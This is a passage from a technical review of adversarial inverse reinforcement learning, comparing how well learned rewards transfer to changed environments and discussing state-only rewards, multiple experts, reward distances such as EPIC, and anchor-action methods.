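In the maze, state-only AIRL closes 98 per cent of the gap between the copied policy and the agent trained on the true reward. On the ant it closes about half. Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze much better than the ant. State-only AIRL does get the ant to move forwards, which no other learned reward in the table did. But the agent trained on the true reward scored 185 points higher with the same optimiser, so the shortfall comes from the learned reward, which is either wrong or harder to optimise from scratch.

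AIRL with the action as input scores about the same in the maze as the copied policy, −31.2 against −29.9. We would expect this from a reward that makes an agent repeat the expert's actions, and Fu and colleagues report that agents trained on such rewards took the old path, which the wall now blocks. The GAN-GCL results are less informative about transfer because that method performed badly even in the source environment.

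Qureshi, Boots and Yip repeated the maze and ant tests in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method, EAIRL, adds a regulariser based on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. They compared it with both versions of AIRL and report that EAIRL's scores came close to the expert's in all five trials, even after transfer.

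### What a state-only reward costs

Restricting g to the state halved AIRL's imitation score on the half-cheetah but lowered it less on other tasks. The score fell from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3 on the intact ant and from −204.7 to −221.5 on a pendulum. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, the ant score fell from 0.82 to 0.73 and the pendulum score from 0.95 to 0.91.

Fu and colleagues knew which test they would run and chose the inputs of g to suit it. Someone with real demonstrations has to choose them without knowing whether the expert's reward depends on its actions.

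Arnob objected to using different settings for imitation and transfer, and tried to use one for both. He replaced AIRL's optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds an entropy bonus with its own weight α and learns from a replay buffer of past transitions. With SAC he found that a state-only reward gave the best imitation, the opposite of Fu and colleagues' result on the half-cheetah. He also worried that a policy can overfit to the source task and become hard to retrain, so he built the policy by multiplying together several simpler ones.

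This last change helps retraining but complicates the test, because if the new policy starts from the old one, its score depends on what the old policy had learned as well as on the reward. Arnob claims in his abstract that his learned reward was useful for retraining under significant changes, but Zhang and colleagues list his study among those where AIRL combined with SAC transferred poorly.

### Learning with PPO and reusing with SAC

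Zhang and colleagues argue for learning the reward in the source environment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than SAC. PPO learns only from transitions that its current policy has just collected. They then train the new policy in the target environment with SAC, which explores more and needs fewer steps because it reuses old data.

They tested five pairs of environments:

| Source | Target | What changes |
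|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Left | the wall's position |
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Multi | a more complicated maze |
| PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi | one complicated maze for another |
| Ant | Ant-Disabled | two legs disabled |
| Ant | Ant-Lengthened | legs twice as long |

For each pair, they tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC in the source and target environments. They also included OPIRL (an off-policy relative of AIRL by Hoshino and colleagues), a policy cloned from the expert, a random policy, and an agent trained on the true reward. They report the scores as learning curves over five random seeds, without final values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

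Learning the reward with PPO and training a new policy on it with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five environment pairs. Both combinations that learned the reward with SAC did poorly. Using PPO for both steps beat the remaining methods only on the simplest maze pair. Its rewards on the other pairs were learned the same way as those that worked with SAC, so the problem was probably in training the new policy. A low transfer score can therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the reward, and experimenters need an agent trained on the true reward to tell which is responsible.

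Because AIRL's reward keeps changing during training, a good score could also come from a lucky choice of when to freeze it. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their preferred combination. They treated the reward as learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million on the ant, then tested five randomly chosen checkpoints from the next million steps, plus the final checkpoint. The scores stayed good across the checkpoints. They also tried expert data sets of 10,000 and 1,000,000 and report that the method was robust to the difference.

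The printed algorithm does not make clear which reward was transferred. It passes the whole logit, log D − log(1 − D), to SAC in the target environment. If the source policy stayed frozen inside that logit, the reward would be close to zero on familiar transitions after successful training, and the new agent would have little to learn from. The good scores suggest that the code transfers g or f, or computes the logit with the new agent's action probabilities.

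### Does SAC count entropy twice?

In their first paper on the subject, Zhang and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. They prove that AIRL with SAC recovers a reward of the form

r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[Δ(s')] − Δ(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')]

where Δ is a function of the state and the averages run over next states and next actions. The first three terms are the true reward with averaged shaping. The last is −γα times the entropy of the policy in the next state. Since this depends on the source dynamics, they conclude that SAC cannot separate the reward from those dynamics.

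The extra term arises because the proof assumes that the imitator maximises return plus an entropy bonus, while the expert maximises return alone. If the expert is instead soft-optimal at the same temperature, as AIRL's theory assumes, the entropy term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, leaving the expression that Zhang and colleagues derive for PPO.

The proof's assumptions are also nearly impossible to satisfy together. They require a single policy to be optimal for r without the bonus and soft-optimal for r'. A soft-optimal policy takes every action with positive probability, but a policy that is optimal without the bonus can do so only if all actions are equally good. The expert must then choose uniformly in every state. If every state has the same number of actions, the extra term is a constant, which doesn't change behaviour in an endless task.

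A different entropy problem is that Zhang and colleagues train SAC on the logit, which already includes an entropy bonus at temperature 1, so SAC's own bonus raises the effective temperature from α to 1 + α. Arnob tried this reward and also tried giving SAC only the reward term g, which keeps the effective temperature at α.

The three-state example shows how much this matters. If the classifier is ideal and the agent is soft-optimal for the resulting reward at some effective temperature, training settles at the values in the table.

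| Effective temperature | How it can arise | Agent takes a | Recovered g(A) − g(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | SAC given g alone, α = 0.2 | 0.957 | 0.69 |
| 1 | PPO given the logit | 0.858 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | SAC given the logit, α = 0.2 | 0.836 | 2.17 |
| 2 | SAC given the logit, α = 1 | 0.765 | 2.62 |

If the exits are swapped and a new agent trains on the recovered g at the same temperature, it takes the correct exit with the probability in the third column. Counting entropy twice with α = 0.2 changes the recovered difference by 9 per cent and hardly affects transfer. No temperature reverses the preference in this example. The error would be less regular in larger tasks, because it comes from a mismatch in how often the agent and the expert visit each state. Still, the effect of double counting alone seems too small to explain a general failure to transfer.

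An expert whose randomness doesn't vary with the stakes is probably a more serious problem. In their imitation tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded a trained SAC agent with a standard deviation of 0.01, apparently the size of the noise in its actions. Fixed noise that small violates the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. The best f then penalises a small deviation as heavily in states where precision is unimportant as in those where it decides the outcome. This would distort the learned reward under any optimiser, so it does not explain why SAC did worse than PPO.

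In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper with the rank condition, Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy argument with one about the variance of off-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm learns from actions that an older policy π_b chose. They assume that it corrects for the difference between π_b and the current policy π by multiplying each update by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). This ratio averages 1, but it varies more as the two policies drift apart, and they argue that the resulting noise spoils the reward.

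SAC's update, as Arnob writes it out, contains no such ratio. It takes a state and action from the buffer and estimates the next state's value using an action from the policy, so nothing needs reweighting. The variance formula in the argument also requires the ratio to be independent of the rest of the update, but both depend on the same action. The later paper reports the same pattern of results on the same five pairs of environments, so it adds a new explanation without a new experiment to test it.

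Old transitions could cause another problem. Arnob's discriminator draws its negatives from the replay buffer but uses the current policy's action probabilities for them. In the three-state example, a similar mismatch raised the recovered difference between A and B from 2 to 4.2. If Zhang and colleagues' SAC version does the same, its rewards would contain a large error. PPO avoids this error because it learns only from fresh data.

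Their version with SAC also updates the policy many times after each classifier update, to stop the classifier from overfitting. That can make the reward swing from round to round. In the earlier example of an agent that fully optimises f, the recovered difference between A and B is about 3.5 in the third round and 0.7 in the fourth. A frozen reward then depends on when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues tested different checkpoints only for rewards learned with PPO, so they cannot rule out this dependence for SAC.

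Testing an off-policy optimiser without an entropy bonus could isolate the role of entropy. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Its returns in the maze varied widely across ten seeds, which they attribute to vanishing gradients. A deterministic policy also fits AIRL poorly, because it has no action density π(a|s) to put into the discriminator. The experiment therefore does not establish why SAC failed.

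Together, the experiments support preferring PPO in practice for learning the reward on these tasks, but neither published explanation holds up. The first paper, a preprint by Zhang and colleagues, also warrants caution because one of its authors has withdrawn a newer version.

### Methods that change how the reward is learned

Other researchers have changed the training objective as well as the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues describe OPIRL as combining AIRL with matching the expert's distribution of transitions, and say it can generalise to unseen environments. In their five pairs, however, OPIRL did worse than learning the reward with PPO and reusing it with SAC. Since they ran the comparison to promote their own method, an independent replication would be more convincing.

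RHIRL, by Xu and colleagues, learns a state-only cost and aims to tolerate noise in both the demonstrations and the control of the system. BC-IRL, by Szot and colleagues, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations. This brings the training objective closer to the transfer test, since both evaluate a reward by the policy it produces. But BC-IRL compares that policy with demonstrations from the source environment, so the learned reward can still contain shaping that is harmless there.

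Gangwani and Peng's I2L imitates the expert without a separate reward-learning stage, even when the expert and the imitator act under different dynamics. A copied policy is a weak baseline for AIRL, because a method that can train in the target environment might recover some of the lost performance without an explicit reward.

### What a good transfer score establishes

The evidence comes from few tasks. Fu and colleagues, Qureshi and colleagues, Arnob, and Zhang and colleagues all used versions of the same maze and ant environments. These studies mostly repeat one kind of test, and methods may have become tuned to these two environments.

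Both tasks also suit AIRL's assumptions, because a state-only g can represent the main part of the true reward. Reaching a goal depends on position, and running forwards depends mostly on speed, which is part of the state. The tests do not cover cases where the expert cares about effort or price and the target environment changes which action takes the least effort or money. In the three-state example with an effort penalty, a state-only g fitted the expert perfectly but led to the wrong exit after the swap.

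A transfer score also depends on only some features of the reward. After the exits are swapped in the three-state example, any g that ranks A above B leads the new agent to the correct exit more than half the time. The wrong reward (−0.9, 2, 0) for S, A and B passes that test perfectly but fails when the agent can stay in S. One successful transfer therefore does not prove that a reward is disentangled.

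Scoring by the true reward without the entropy bonus favours recovered rewards that are too large. Suppose the recovered reward difference between A and B is 4 instead of 2. After the swap, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 takes the correct exit 97 per cent of the time, and its true reward on each second step averages 0.95. An agent trained on the true reward averages 0.72 because it acts more randomly. An agent trained on the true reward is therefore not a strict upper limit when the training objective includes entropy.

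### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A transfer test requires a full training run for every target environment, and its outcome depends on the optimiser. One alternative is to measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, but comparing their values directly would count harmless shaping as error.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores shaping in 2020, under the name Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

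C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn from fixed distributions. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R leaves C unchanged because the extra Φ terms cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the two rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale, and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

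The next table gives the distance of several rewards from the true one in the three-state example. The distances are calculated with states, actions and next states drawn uniformly, and with both actions treated as available, with equal reward, in A and B.

| Reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| True reward shaped by the next state | 0 |
| State-only g = (−0.9, 2, 0) | 0.40 |
| Equilibrium f, stored by action | 0.71 |
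| Reversed reward (0, −1, 1) | 1 |

A distance of 0.71 means a correlation of zero, so by this measure the equilibrium f is no closer to the true reward than an unrelated reward is. f still reproduces the expert exactly in the source environment. The distance is large because the comparison includes transitions that never occur there, such as taking a and arriving in B, and f's value for these transitions is determined by the action. EPIC does not use transition probabilities, unlike the distance that Skalse and Abate used to compare rewards in a particular target environment.

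For the same reason, EPIC can be stricter than a transfer test. The reward (−0.9, 2, 0) is at a distance of 0.40 from the true reward but works perfectly after the swap, because the swap doesn't test the error in S. EPIC can also be more lenient, because scale doesn't affect it. The reward (0, 1.9, −1.9) is at a distance of 0, but a soft-optimal agent trained on it at temperature 1 takes the better exit 97 per cent of the time instead of 86 per cent.

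## Other ways to remove the shaping ambiguity

An observer can record the expert in more than one environment, or use prior knowledge of some of the rewards, instead of assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

### Recording the expert in two environments

Suppose the expert in the three-state example demonstrates once with the original exits and once with the exits swapped, and pursues the same reward both times. The observer allows the reward in S to depend on the action. The expert's choices in the original environment give

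r(S,a) − r(S,b) + 0.9 [r(A) − r(B)] = 1.8

and its choices after the swap give

r(S,a) − r(S,b) − 0.9 [r(A) − r(B)] = −1.8

Adding the equations shows that the two actions in S have the same reward, and subtracting them shows that A's reward is 2 higher than B's. The equilibrium f, which attributes the whole preference to the action, satisfies the first equation but not the second.

In general, a reward that explains the expert in one environment can differ from the true reward only by averaged shaping under that environment's dynamics. If it also explains the expert in a second environment, the same difference must be averaged shaping there too. So there must be two functions of the state, w_1 and w_2, with

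w_1(s) − γ_1 Σ_s' T_1(s'|s,a) w_1(s') = w_2(s) − γ_2 Σ_s' T_2(s'|s,a) w_2(s')

for every state and action. Constant functions always solve this equation. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant function, in which case both sides of the equation are constant and so is the error in the reward. They prove that the observer then finds either one reward that explains both experts, up to a constant, or none. Finding none means that some assumption is false. For example, the experts may have different rewards, or one of them may not be soft-optimal.

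The swap alone is not enough. Setting both functions to 0 in S and to 1 in A and B solves the equation, and adding the resulting error to the true reward gives the wrong reward (−0.9, 2, 0) again. No second environment would be enough in this example. Its four state-action pairs give four equations, but determining the six unknown values of the two functions up to a constant takes five independent equations. A third environment adds four equations and only three unknowns. If action b keeps the agent in S there, the expert takes a 55 per cent of the time under the true reward, but would take it 78 per cent of the time under (−0.9, 2, 0).

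Both experts also need the same temperature, or temperatures that the observer knows. If the expert in the swapped environment had a temperature of 2, its log-odds would be −0.9 instead of −1.8. An observer who assumed a temperature of 1 would conclude that action a earns 0.45 more than b and that A is only 1.5 better than B. The observer could not detect the mistake, because two equations with two unknowns leave no third equation to check the answer against.

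AIRL's classifier could use the same evidence. With deterministic dynamics, it would need one reward term g(s,a) shared by all the environments and a separate shaping term for each. At equilibrium, the shared g would have to satisfy the equations above, so if the environments differ enough, g would be correct up to a constant even if it depended on the action.

### Checking whether the environments differ enough

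Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check because it refers to every possible pair of functions. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues replace it with a matrix rank calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ_1 T_1 and I − γ_2 T_2 for that action side by side, then stack the results for all actions. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For three experts, a larger matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

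They drew 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always the required 35. They also tested a grid of 100 cells in which the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell, with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. They recovered an action-dependent reward there, up to a constant. The edges of the grid probably matter, because an agent that tries to leave the grid stays where it is. If every move led to a neighbouring cell, the checkerboard error would fit both experts.

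Estimated transition probabilities make the rank unreliable, so Rolland and colleagues check whether the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε √(2|A|) max(γ_1, γ_2), where ε bounds the estimation error in each transition matrix. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

The two experts may also act under the same dynamics with different discount factors. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another cancels w_1(s) and w_2(s), so the average of γ_1 w_1 − γ_2 w_2 over next states must be the same for both actions. If the actions satisfy the spanning condition for state-only rewards, then γ_1 w_1 − γ_2 w_2 equals some constant k. Substituting this into the original equation gives w_1 − w_2 = k. Since the discount factors differ, w_1 and w_2 must both be constant.

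Rolland and colleagues prove that the spanning condition is also necessary. A second discount factor therefore removes the need for a state-only reward but still requires the same condition on the dynamics. In the three-state example, it would reveal the difference between A and B but not how they compare with S.

### Nearly identical environments

Two environments that differ only slightly can pass the rank test and still give an imprecise estimate of the reward difference. Suppose that each action in the second environment reaches its usual exit 90 per cent of the time. The factor 0.9 in the first equation then becomes 0.72 in the second, so the observer estimates r(A) − r(B) by dividing the difference between two log-odds by 0.18, instead of the 1.8 used after the swap. If the true value of r(A) − r(B) is 2 and the observer records a thousand choices in S from each environment, the standard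 error of the estimate would be about 0.67, compared with 0.07 after the swap.

In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure such differences by the principal angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetermined. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines or planes to higher dimensions. In the example, the largest angle is about 84 degrees for the swap and 6 degrees for the near-copy. The angles also matter for transfer from a single environment. As Villin and colleagues summarise the result, a reward transfers only to dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would reveal sufficiently similar parts of the reward.

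### Transfer without full identification

An observer who cares about one target environment may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that explains two experts produces an optimal agent in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards further. The environments with the original and swapped exits together satisfy this condition for any target in which the agent still alternates between S and the other two states.

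The condition is useful in tasks with exogenous variables, where no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues built a grid in which a random wind pushes the agent one extra cell. Once four experts had acted under different wind distributions, further experts added no information about the reward. An agent trained on the recovered reward then behaved optimally under a new wind distribution.

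A second test used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identification would require a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The recovered reward still satisfied the transfer condition for a firm whose productivity was 15 times as volatile as that of the more volatile firm in the data. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment). This assumption identified the reward exactly, including the constant.

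### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Changing the environment can be easier than recording an expert. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory that can easily alter the friction or mass of objects but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In their method, the learner has a fixed list of environments and chooses in each round where the expert should demonstrate.

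The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. If the temperature is wrong, the guarantees gain an error term proportional to how suboptimal the expert appears at that temperature.

Villin and colleagues compare environments by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward weights. High curvature in some direction means that a small change in the weights would visibly change the expert's behaviour, so few demonstrations are needed to estimate that combination of weights. Demonstrations in that environment cannot determine the weights along directions with zero curvature. The other directions form the environment's identifiable subspace.

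The learner adds up the curvature from all the demonstrations so far, then requests the next one in the environment that would add the most in directions where the total is still small. For example, after many runs with the original exits, another such run mostly repeats an equation that is already well estimated, while a run with swapped exits supplies a new one. Because the curvature depends on the unknown reward, the method first cycles through the whole list of environments until its reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

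Villin and colleagues prove that if the learner runs n rounds and sees m demonstrations in each, its loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors. The loss is how far an agent trained on the learned reward falls short under the true reward, with the entropy bonus included. It shrinks faster than the errors in the weights, which shrink like 1/√(nm), because near the optimum it depends on the squares of those errors. The rate depends on how many directions the environments jointly identify, and the number of environments on the list affects only the length of the initial phase. The proof requires the initial phase to take up at most half the rounds and m to stay below a limit.

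For a target environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It reflects how strongly behaviour in the target depends on parts of the reward that no environment on the list reveals.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. They built lists of ten environments, recorded 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten environments are about equally distinct from one another. In the second, some are much more distinct than others.

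| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycling | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy cloned from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several environments rather than one. Actively choosing the environments helps more in the second column, where cycling through them wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In both columns, IRL from a single environment, which leaves the ambiguity unresolved, did worse than a cloned policy.

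In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling throughout did after 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations rests on this result, but the guarantee relies on the initial cycling, which this variant omits. The variant with initial cycling caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal expert chooses its actions uniformly, which shows that the reward is the same in every cell it can reach.

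All these tasks were small enough to solve without approximation. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work. The method also needs an optimal policy for every environment on the list, which takes a lot of work when the list is long.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually have demonstrations from only one environment, since they can't rearrange a market to see what people would do. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming in advance that one action, often doing nothing or taking an outside option, has a reward of zero in every state. Hao and colleagues trace this practice to Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement and to a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller. Geng and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in machine learning with what they called anchor actions, whose reward g(s) is known but need not be zero.

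One known reward per state is exactly what the ambiguity requires. If a† is the anchor action, the formula of Cao and colleagues for the rewards that explain a policy becomes, at temperature 1, an equation for the missing value function:

v(s) = g(s) − log π_E(a†|s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a†) v(s')

This equation has the form of a value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and collects g(s) − log π_E(a†|s) at each step. For γ below 1 it has exactly one solution v, which determines the rewards for all other actions. This holds even if the dynamics are random and the other rewards depend on the action in any way.

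However, the equation has a solution for every policy and every choice of g, so demonstrations from one environment can never show that an anchor is wrong. For example, suppose a bus has either low or high mileage. Keeping the engine takes a low-mileage bus to high mileage, where it stays until the manager replaces the engine. The running cost is 0 at low mileage and 2 at high mileage, and a new engine always costs 3. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal manager replaces the engine 14 per cent of the time at low mileage and 55 per cent of the time at high mileage. The next table gives the rewards recovered from these choices under two anchors.

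| Choice | True reward | Anchor: replacing earns 0 | Anchor: keeping earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, low mileage | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep, high mileage | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace, low mileage | −3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Replace, high mileage | −3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first anchor is wrong by 3 in both states, which adds 3 to every reward and changes no decision. The second anchor is right at low mileage but wrong by 2 at high mileage, which also makes the reward for replacing wrong. The recovered reward for replacing a worn engine is positive, but the true reward is −3.

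Now suppose the supplier starts sending worn engines, so that replacing one leaves the bus at high mileage. Under the true reward, the manager would replace a high-mileage bus's engine 27 per cent of the time, since the reward for replacing it is one lower than for keeping it and the mileage stays high either way. An agent trained with the first anchor would do the same, but one trained with the second would replace the engine 69 per cent of the time. The reward therefore transfers only if the anchor is true up to a constant that is the same in every state.

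Sometimes an observer can measure the anchor instead of assuming it. Hao and colleagues note that in medicine, historical records may contain outcomes of patients who received standard care. The average outcome in each state then estimates the average reward under standard care, which can replace a single action's reward as the anchor.

### Recovering an anchored reward without an adversary

Once there is an anchor, an observer doesn't need a discriminator or a learning agent. Hao and colleagues describe a construction that they take from van der Laan and colleagues (2025). With a single anchor action it amounts to the following steps:

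1. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Its output gives log π_E(a|s), the quantity that AIRL's f reaches only at equilibrium.
2. Find the function q that satisfies q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[q(s',a†)], where the average runs over next states. One way is to repeat a regression that predicts the right-hand side from s and a, using the recorded next states.
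3. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = q(s,a) − q(s,a†) + g(s).

The second step averages over next states, so random dynamics do not cause the misfit they cause in AIRL. The procedure also uses only recorded transitions, whereas AIRL has to run its agent in the source environment. Rawat and Rust consider a related approach promising, which uses temporal-difference learning (estimating values from successive predictions) for the second stage of the economists' two-step methods.

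The accuracy of the recovered reward depends heavily on the anchor action, because step 3 subtracts q(s,a†) from every other value in the state. If the expert takes the anchor action 2 per cent of the time and the data contain 500 visits to a state, the observer sees it about ten times there, and its estimated log-probability is typically off by about 0.3. If the anchor action also keeps the agent in that state, this error accumulates over future steps and reaches about 3 in q(s,a†) when γ = 0.9. An action with a known reward is therefore a poor anchor if the expert rarely takes it.

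### Estimating the reward and the target policy together

The obvious way to use a recovered reward is to estimate it, freeze it and then solve the target environment. Hao and colleagues call this approach modular and compare it with estimating the reward and solving the target environment at the same time. They assume an anchor and recorded transitions from both environments, but the target transitions don't need to come from an expert.

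In the modular approach, an error in the source estimate carries over to the target reward and changes the target values proportionally. Part of this error is avoidable. A fitted q usually does not satisfy the equation in step 2 exactly, for instance because the optimiser stopped early. The mismatch, called the residual, shows the direction in which q is wrong.

Replacing the function q with a single number shows how to use the residual. Suppose the equation is q = 0.2 + 0.9q, whose solution is 2, and the optimiser stops at 1.5. The residual is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.05. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, the difference between 1.5 and the solution. Hao and colleagues prove that solving the source and target equations jointly makes this correction automatically. Near the solution, the joint method in effect adds the source residual, converted in this way, to the target equation, so a small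 error in q cancels out.

The joint method can't correct every error. Inaccurate estimates of the transition probabilities affect both methods, and so does an inaccurate estimate of the expert's policy, unless one adds a further correction that Hao and colleagues derive. The source data must also cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Hao and colleagues caution that the joint method won't necessarily do better on every finite sample, because it solves a larger estimation problem.

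They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations, using no treatment as the anchor. The target environment had different clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The table compares the methods with only 2,500 expert episodes but 25,000 episodes from the target. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy.

| Target temperature | Measure | Modular | Joint |
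|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | squared error in state values | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | regret | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |

The joint method reduced the error in the values by more than 90 per cent but the regret by only 2 to 4 per cent. An agent's choices depend on differences in value between actions, so large errors in the values can leave its policy almost unchanged. A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction had about the same regret as the full joint method, although its squared error in the reward was nearly four times as large. The improvement therefore matters most when someone needs accurate predictions of value, such as the expected outcome for a patient. The experiment assumes that the anchor is true, so it does not test the effect of a false one.

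### Comparison with the state-only assumption

These approaches differ in what they require of the observer and in whether the data can reveal a false assumption. In a task with 16 states and four actions, each expert supplies 48 independent observations. The last column of the table gives the number of observations left over after solving for the reward, each of which could contradict the assumptions.

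| Approach | What the observer needs | What perfect data determine | Spare observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | a true reward that ignores actions, and actions whose effects differ enough | the reward, up to a constant | 33 |
| Two environments | the same reward in both, and dynamics that differ enough | an action-dependent reward, up to a constant | 33 |
| Two discount factors | the same reward under both, and actions whose effects differ enough | an action-dependent reward, up to a constant | 33 |
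| Anchor | the true reward of one action in every state | an action-dependent reward, including the constant | 0 |

The state-only assumption requires the least extra information, since it needs neither a second environment nor prior knowledge of any reward. If each state had two actions instead of four, the first three approaches would each have only one spare observation. An anchor allows the most general reward from a single environment, but its accuracy depends entirely on the observer's prior knowledge.

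Data from a second environment can also test an anchor. In the bus example, both anchors fit the manager's original choices perfectly, but they lead to different predictions for the period of worn engines. If managers of high-mileage buses replaced the engine 27 per cent of the time in that period, the observer could reject the assumption that keeping it costs nothing.
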